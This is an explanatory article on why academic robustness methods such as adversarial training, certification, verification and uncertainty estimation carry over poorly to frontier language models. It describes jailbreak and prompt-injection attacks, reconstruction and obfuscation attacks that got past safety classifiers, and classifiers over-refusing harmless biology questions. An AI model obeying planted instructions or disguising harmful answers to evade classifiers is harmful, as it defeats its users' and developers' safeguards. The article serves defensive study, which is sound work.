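# Academic safety methods that failed to carry over to frontier language models

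## Four safety methods and the systems they were built for

In the 2010s and early 2020s, academic machine learning researchers developed four families of methods for making neural networks safer: adversarial training, certified robustness, formal verification and Bayesian uncertainty estimation. They worked mostly with small networks, especially ones that classify images. The most capable AI systems are now large language models, which can write prose and software and operate a computer. The companies that build them make little use of these methods in their original form, and researchers disagree about why.

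A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Data pass through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong each answer is (the loss), and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

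### Classifiers and their test sets

An image classifier takes a picture of fixed size, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. Most of the research used a few public datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs. The ImageNet competition used 1,000 categories, with 1.3 million training images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers held back, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes.

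Every team trained on the same pictures and took the same hidden test, so the teams could be ranked by a single error rate. An answer counted as wrong if the true label was not among the network's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

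In image classification, each picture comes with a label, and the network's answer is correct if it matches that label. The space of possible inputs is also well defined. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072, so a researcher can measure the distance between two images and reason about all the points between them.

### Adversarial examples

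Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers with high test accuracy could still be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and ran a numerical search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every network and every picture they tried, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. In one published set, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

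Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and about half the answers were still correct. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail completely against someone who searches for its errors. When digits were altered to fool one model, other models misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

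Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A unit in a network's first layer adds up thousands of pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift increases the sum. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the sum grows by ε × m × n, so the total change rises with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. In their best-known demonstration, a shift equal to the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. It is still unclear how much of the phenomenon this explains, and theorists were working on it as late as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*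 (2026).

### Threat models and the perturbation ball

No network resists every kind of interference, so a claim of robustness has to come with a list of the kinds it covers. Security researchers call this a threat model, and it states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

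An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A "white-box" attacker has the network's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send it inputs and see its answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, following the old cryptographic principle that a system's design will not stay secret. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and most published defences failed once somebody tried one.

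The field settled on limiting the attacker to a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, lists three ways to measure this distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

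A common limit on the attacker's changes is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, which lets the attacker move every pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A value of 120 can then become any of the 17 values from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 such values, so the ball around one image holds up to about 10^3,780 different images, nearly all of which a person would take for the original. That is too many to test one by one, so an attacker has to search the ball efficiently, and a defender who wants certainty has to reason about the whole ball at once.

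An attack that searches within a fixed distance of the original input can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy. A one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes inside a small ball around the original input, and researchers knew this. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to measure progress against, and because a network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The ball is therefore a minimum test, and passing it is little evidence that a network can withstand attackers who aren't confined to it.

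### What the four methods offered

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation enough to make the idea practical in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues gave it a general mathematical form in 2017. The resulting network resists, in practice, attacks that change an input by no more than a chosen amount, but there is no proof that a better attack within that limit would fail.

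Certified robustness methods prove, either exactly or at a stated confidence such as 99.9%, that no input in a given set changes the model's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) present these methods as a reaction to defences that had looked sound in experiments and then failed against stronger attacks. They study randomized smoothing, a technique other researchers had recently proposed, which certifies a model by taking a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. They proved the first tight guarantee for it, meaning one that nobody can enlarge without knowing more about the model. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only kind of certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

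Formal verification came from hardware and software engineering. It means proving mathematically that a network satisfies a precisely stated property, called the specification, for every input in a set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network will always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20.

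Certified robustness and formal verification overlap. When the specification is that the answer stays constant throughout a ball of inputs, a verifier's proof is also a robustness certificate, and Li and colleagues place both kinds of tool in one taxonomy. Verification can also check properties unrelated to attacks, as in the aircraft case.

Bayesian uncertainty estimation is the oldest of the four methods. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) trace it to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995, and date most of the approximations for modern deep networks to after 2010. Instead of a single set of weights, the method keeps a posterior, which is the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data. When plausible settings of the weights produce different answers, the system has reason to report uncertainty.

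Bayesian methods address a danger that exists even without an attacker, which is that a network gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence and nobody thinks to check it. A posterior captures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data. The practical goal is usually calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct.

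### How a language model differs

At each step, a language model is also a classifier. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 500-token reply takes 500 rounds, and with that vocabulary there are 10^2,500 possible replies of that length. For most requests, a great many of these replies would be acceptable, and there is no list of the acceptable ones.

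Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism weighs the parts of the input by their relevance to one another. The pretrained model continues harmful text, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, as readily as harmless text.

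Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of good replies. In the classic form of preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Developers also teach refusals at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model generate intermediate steps before it answers. The report also says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

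A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, trained by a large developer. Developers increasingly deploy these models as agents. In an agent, software uses the model's output to operate tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, then feeds the result back to the model as input for the next step. A mistake by an agent can therefore delete a file or send money to a stranger.

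The two main attacks on these systems are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes successful jailbreaks that rely on role-play, social engineering, very long inputs and strings of apparent gibberish added to a request. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain the line "forward the last ten invoices to this address". The model receives the user's request and that line as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will obey only the user.

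The networks also differ in size. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had about 13,000 weights each, and well-known ImageNet classifiers had between several million and somewhat over a hundred million. Developers of frontier models rarely publish how many weights their models have, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion.

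| | Classifier of the 2010s | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One item of fixed size, such as 3,072 pixel values | Text of any length up to a large limit, often with images and files |
| Output | One label from a fixed list | Free text, or commands that other software carries out |
| What counts as failure | The answer differs from the known label | Harmful, false or unauthorised output, in the judgement of people or of another model |
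| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small fixed amount | In a jailbreak, the whole prompt; in a prompt injection, any web page, file or message that the model takes in |
| Number of parameters | Thousands to somewhat over a hundred million | Mostly undisclosed; about a trillion in Kimi K2 |

### What it means for a method to carry over

A method carries over if a developer reports using it to train, test or deploy a frontier model. Each method gets one of three grades. It is *used unchanged* if the developer applies it to the same kind of object as in the original research: a perturbation ball, a certificate, a formal specification or a posterior over weights. It is *used in altered form* if the developer keeps the central idea but replaces that object, for instance by training against jailbreaks that human testers wrote instead of pixel changes inside a ball. It is *absent*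 if no developer reports either use.

Under this standard, a method counts as absent until a developer adopts it, even if a university group has shown that it is possible by certifying a small open model. The standard is probably too strict, because companies do not publish everything they do, and a method that one of them uses without disclosing it will also look absent.

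## What frontier developers use to make models safe

The evidence on whether the four methods reached frontier models comes from developers' published research and the safety documents they release with their models. Publication counts are the weaker evidence because a company can publish a method without using it.

### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covering January 2022 to July 2024. A paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to concern the development of AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They found 80 such papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

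Thirty-one papers (39%) were on human feedback, meaning better ways to use people's judgements in training. Nineteen (24%) were on interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's inner workings into concepts people understand. Ten (13%) were on robustness, 9 (11%) on tests for dangerous capabilities, and 2 (3%) on safety by design, which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave.

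These categories don't exactly match the four methods. Uncertainty estimation has no category of its own. Robustness includes adversarial training but also work on unfamiliar situations that don't involve an attacker, so at most about 10 papers are on adversarial training and certified robustness combined.

The count also excludes any research the companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because explaining a defence helps attackers get round it. They don't say the same of safety by design, which they expect to progress slowly without outside funding because companies have little incentive to pursue it.

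A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, which here means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is only partly independent confirmation, because some of the company data came from Delaney and colleagues.

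Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at the main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. These rankings come from a July 2026 count in which a language model sorted nearly 56,000 accepted papers by title and abstract. The model classed only 114 papers from 2019 to 2022 as safety research, so it must have put most of that period's work on image classifiers in other categories. It classed 298 papers as adversarial robustness over the whole period to 2026, so at least 184 of them are from 2023 or later. Academics therefore kept publishing in the area, and it lost first place because other areas grew faster.

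### What the companies say they do

OpenAI names one of the four methods, adversarial training, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September. The company says it used the method to make the model resist prompt injections. The attacks came from a separate model, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), that earns a reward in training whenever it gets another model to follow a planted instruction. This is an altered form of adversarial training, since no perturbation ball limits what the attacker may write.

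In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for the model to resist than OpenAI's, because the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's tests would imply only about a 3% chance of a failure in 15 independent attempts.

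The evidence in the card's robustness chapter consists entirely of failure rates against particular attackers, with no certificate covering attacks that nobody has tried. The chapter on hallucinations measures how often the model makes factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, but not how uncertain the model was. A later section covers other ways that developers and academics get confidence estimates from language models. OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that make harmful help harder to obtain and a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools.

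Google (2026) describes a similar combination. It uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring models into line with its content policies, and adds safety filters and extra system instructions outside the model. For the most severe risks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, procedures for noticing when a model reaches one, and plans for mitigation. The framework is used to decide when a model needs protection, and could in principle accommodate any of the four methods. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists jailbreak resistance among the known limitations and says the company is still working to improve it.

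Anthropic's most visible safeguards operate outside the model. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go to a less capable model instead. Safety classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model, flag these questions. In most applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser settings.

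The classifiers have flagged many harmless requests. Users had been switched to a weaker model for asking about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests its models against attackers. It reported that Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

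### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its classifiers than about most of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's refusals on the great majority of questions in a field. The concern was that someone without scientific training could use such a jailbreak to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of limited use.

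Unlike the perturbation ball, this threat model restricts only what counts as success, not what the attacker may write.

The 2025 system has two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the reply as the model produces it. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a set threshold. To teach this classifier to judge a reply from its beginning, the researchers labelled whole replies as harmful or harmless and penalised the classifier for its error at each token.

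Language models also wrote much of the training data. The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. The chemical weapons version allows content explaining high-school chemistry but blocks content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without the usual refusal training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They also gave a model descriptions of those techniques and had it invent new attacks. Finally, they added a lot of harmless material to reduce false alarms.

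Two of the academic methods have loose counterparts here. Training on machine-written attacks resembles adversarial training, except that the researchers train the classifier rather than the model it guards. The constitution serves as a specification, but a phrase such as "restricted chemicals" leaves the exact boundary to the classifier, and that boundary is too vague to prove theorems about.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of the classifier by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions using a single jailbreak strategy. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because of an engineering fault, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered.

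The early version also refused far too many legitimate requests. The researchers then trained improved classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them automatically on jailbreaks held out from training. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The long human test covered only the early version, not the improved one with acceptable running costs.

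### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something innocent, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier received only the reply, so it could not determine what the disguised terms meant.

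Attacks like these can make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues remained concerned, because such a wide difference between attacks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The developers replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. To reduce that, they screened all traffic with a first stage that needs little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

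In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing each token. For one open model of moderate size, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of such a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

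final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on deep ensembles, a technique from uncertainty estimation, as a precedent. However, they use the combined score to catch more attacks, not to measure uncertainty.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

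| Design | Running cost relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries submitted | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

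The final system clearly saves a lot of compute, but whether it reduces refusals, and by how much, depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, their own rebuilt version of the older pair had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final system.

The robustness figures are based on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the older pair's rate, about four would have been found in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that the design change helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds.

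Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. No one in the reward programme had found such a jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe either, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

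### A protected system around a vulnerable model

The classifiers do not change the weights of the model they protect. In the 2025 test, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own, and the system that combined the same model with classifiers refused more than 95%. When the engineering fault let text through after an alarm, the model kept answering. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and its own refusals would be the only safeguard left.

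The protection also covers only what the constitution describes. Classifiers trained to recognise weapons chemistry would not stop an agent from obeying a hidden instruction to forward someone's invoices, because an email with invoices attached contains nothing about weapons. To prevent that, a developer needs a different classifier, limits on what the agent can do, or a model that resists the instruction.

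OpenAI tests the model's own robustness separately from that of its production safeguards. It measured the jailbreak scores in the Astra card with those safeguards switched off, and credits the improvement to robustness training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar work at Anthropic, and their next steps include training models to resist requests for disguised answers.

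## Adversarial training of image classifiers

The adversarial training that OpenAI reports for its language models began as a method for image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues derived the training procedure from a formula for what a robust network has to achieve.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering that image:

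min over θ of the average, over (x, y) drawn from D, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that such pairs come from. In practice, the average runs over the training images.
- δ is the attacker's change, with one number for each pixel value.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, it usually confines x + δ to the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around x.
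- L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is training. Statisticians have studied min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the network, whichever attack produces it. However, finding the true maximum over the ball is impractical for a network of useful size, so training uses an attack that finds a high loss, with no proof that it is the highest.

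### One training step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation, although the attacker climbs towards a higher loss.) Each step applies the rule

new x = Π( x + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point outside the ball back to the nearest point inside it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a limit of eight levels. One training step then goes as follows:

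1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8 levels, so that the attack starts at a random point in the ball.
2. Run the network forward to compute the loss, then backward to compute how the loss would change with each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Set any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original back to the 8-level limit.
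5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Run the network on the finished images and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

Suppose a pixel value is originally 120 and the random start moves it to 125. If the loss rises with brightness, the first step takes the value to 127. The second would take it to 129, which is outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 128. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen as the other pixels change.

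The method depends on PGD finding something close to the worst image in the ball. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images and attacked each from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at many different images, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, although a much worse image could still exist in the ball.

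Step 6 also needs a justification, because the worst image changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that updating the weights with the gradient computed at the worst image still lowers the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds here. However, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, which is evidence that the step works anyway.

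Network size mattered a great deal in adversarial training. The boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole ball around each image, not just the image itself, so it needs a more complicated shape. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

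### The cost of training, and cheaper versions

Each attack step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With K attack steps, a batch therefore needs K + 1 passes in each direction, where ordinary training needs one. A ten-step attack brings the total to eleven, but training takes somewhat less arithmetic than this count implies. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. The figure is probably lower than eleven because the attack steps need gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

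*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) removed most of the extra computation that adversarial training requires by using a single backward pass to compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. The algorithm updates the attack and the network together. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can grow stronger, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. The paper reported robustness comparable to that of PGD training, with little more computation than ordinary training.

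An even simpler option is to attack with a single step. Mądry and colleagues had found that this failed for large perturbations, because the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that the method works about as well as PGD training if the single step starts from a random point in the ball. Each pass through the data then takes as much computation as two ordinary passes.

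The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network of each kind. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks. The networks also differed in design, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Training method | Approximate cost relative to ordinary training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
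|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 8 times as many passes | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| "Free" | About the same | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Single step, random start | Twice | 83.34% | 43.21% |

Single-step training is less reliable than these figures suggest. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been learning normally suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. A one-step attack works well only if the loss is roughly linear across the ball. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. The problem returns with a larger ball. At 16/255, single-step training with a random start gave 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step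 PGD training.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was 64.2% when the attacker had no access to the weights and built the attack on a separately trained copy.

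With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training raised the error rate on those images from 4.8% to 12.7%, in exchange for classifying just under half of attacked images correctly. That is a poor trade for a product that mostly receives unaltered images.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the network's limited capacity, because it has to fit a more complicated boundary. Another likely cause is that some useful patterns in an image are very faint. An ordinary network can use them to predict the label, but an attacker could erase or reverse them by changing pixel values by a few levels. Adversarial training penalises the network for relying on such patterns, so the network loses some real information.

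The widely used loss function TRADES lets developers adjust the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. It adds the loss on the unaltered image to a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions. A larger weight gives more robustness and less accuracy. Larger networks and much more training data have reduced the drop in accuracy. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, although the best ordinary networks are now close to 100%.

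### Changes outside the ball

The objective contains no term for images outside S, so it does not directly train the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues saw this effect on MNIST, where they trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. It was 89.3% accurate against the strongest attack they tried at that size, but accuracy fell sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed 0.3. No classifier could stay accurate against much larger changes, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

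The set of allowed images also depends on how distance is measured. Researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks against changes with an ℓ2 (straight-line) length of up to 0.5. This lets an attacker change one pixel value by 127 of its 255 levels if the rest stay fixed, while the usual ℓ∞ ball allows only 8 levels. The ℓ∞ ball lets all 3,072 values change by 8 levels, but that gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so neither ball contains the other. A slight rotation of a picture falls outside both, since it can change the pixels along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels.

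Some protection carries over from one kind of change to another. The MNIST network, trained only against changes limited at each pixel, was still fairly accurate against ℓ2 changes large enough to confuse a person. That accuracy was measured with PGD and may be too high, because later tests of the same network found that a gradient-free attack caused more errors than PGD.

### Why rival defences failed

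Researchers proposed many alternatives to adversarial training. Some defences cleaned the image before classifying it, for instance by filtering out fine detail, while others used a second network to detect and reject attacked images. Most of these needed less compute than adversarial training and were reported to work better. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) states that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so researchers typically break eight to thirteen in one paper.

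The usual fault was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust in tests, but images within the allowed perturbation range can still fool it.

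An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it, for example by replacing it with a smooth function when computing gradients. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. An attack that uses only the network's outputs needs no gradient. Many researchers who proposed these defences had tested them only with standard PGD or a weaker attack, so their results mostly showed the limits of the attack.

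Adversarial training remained effective because it has no separate component for an attacker to bypass. It trains the classifier to lower its loss on altered images, and stronger attacks have caused only somewhat more errors than the original tests did.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 it was hard to know which published robustness figures to believe. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test that anyone could run without choosing settings.

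"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" first addressed two weaknesses in PGD, one of which was its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

The second weakness was the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it brings the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best competing score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Auto-PGD with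 cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, which would make the network seem almost perfectly robust, but with the new loss accuracy fell to 41.16%.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two older attacks. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, makes random changes and keeps those that help. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

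Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 networks from recent papers, not counting defences that use randomness. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and an MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The network from Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, and several defences reported to be more robust than it turned out to be weaker. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks all used a variation of adversarial training.

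AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks, so a network could pass it and still fail against an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein therefore recommend it as a minimum test. Its main benefit was making results from different papers comparable.

### Can AI agents break the defences?

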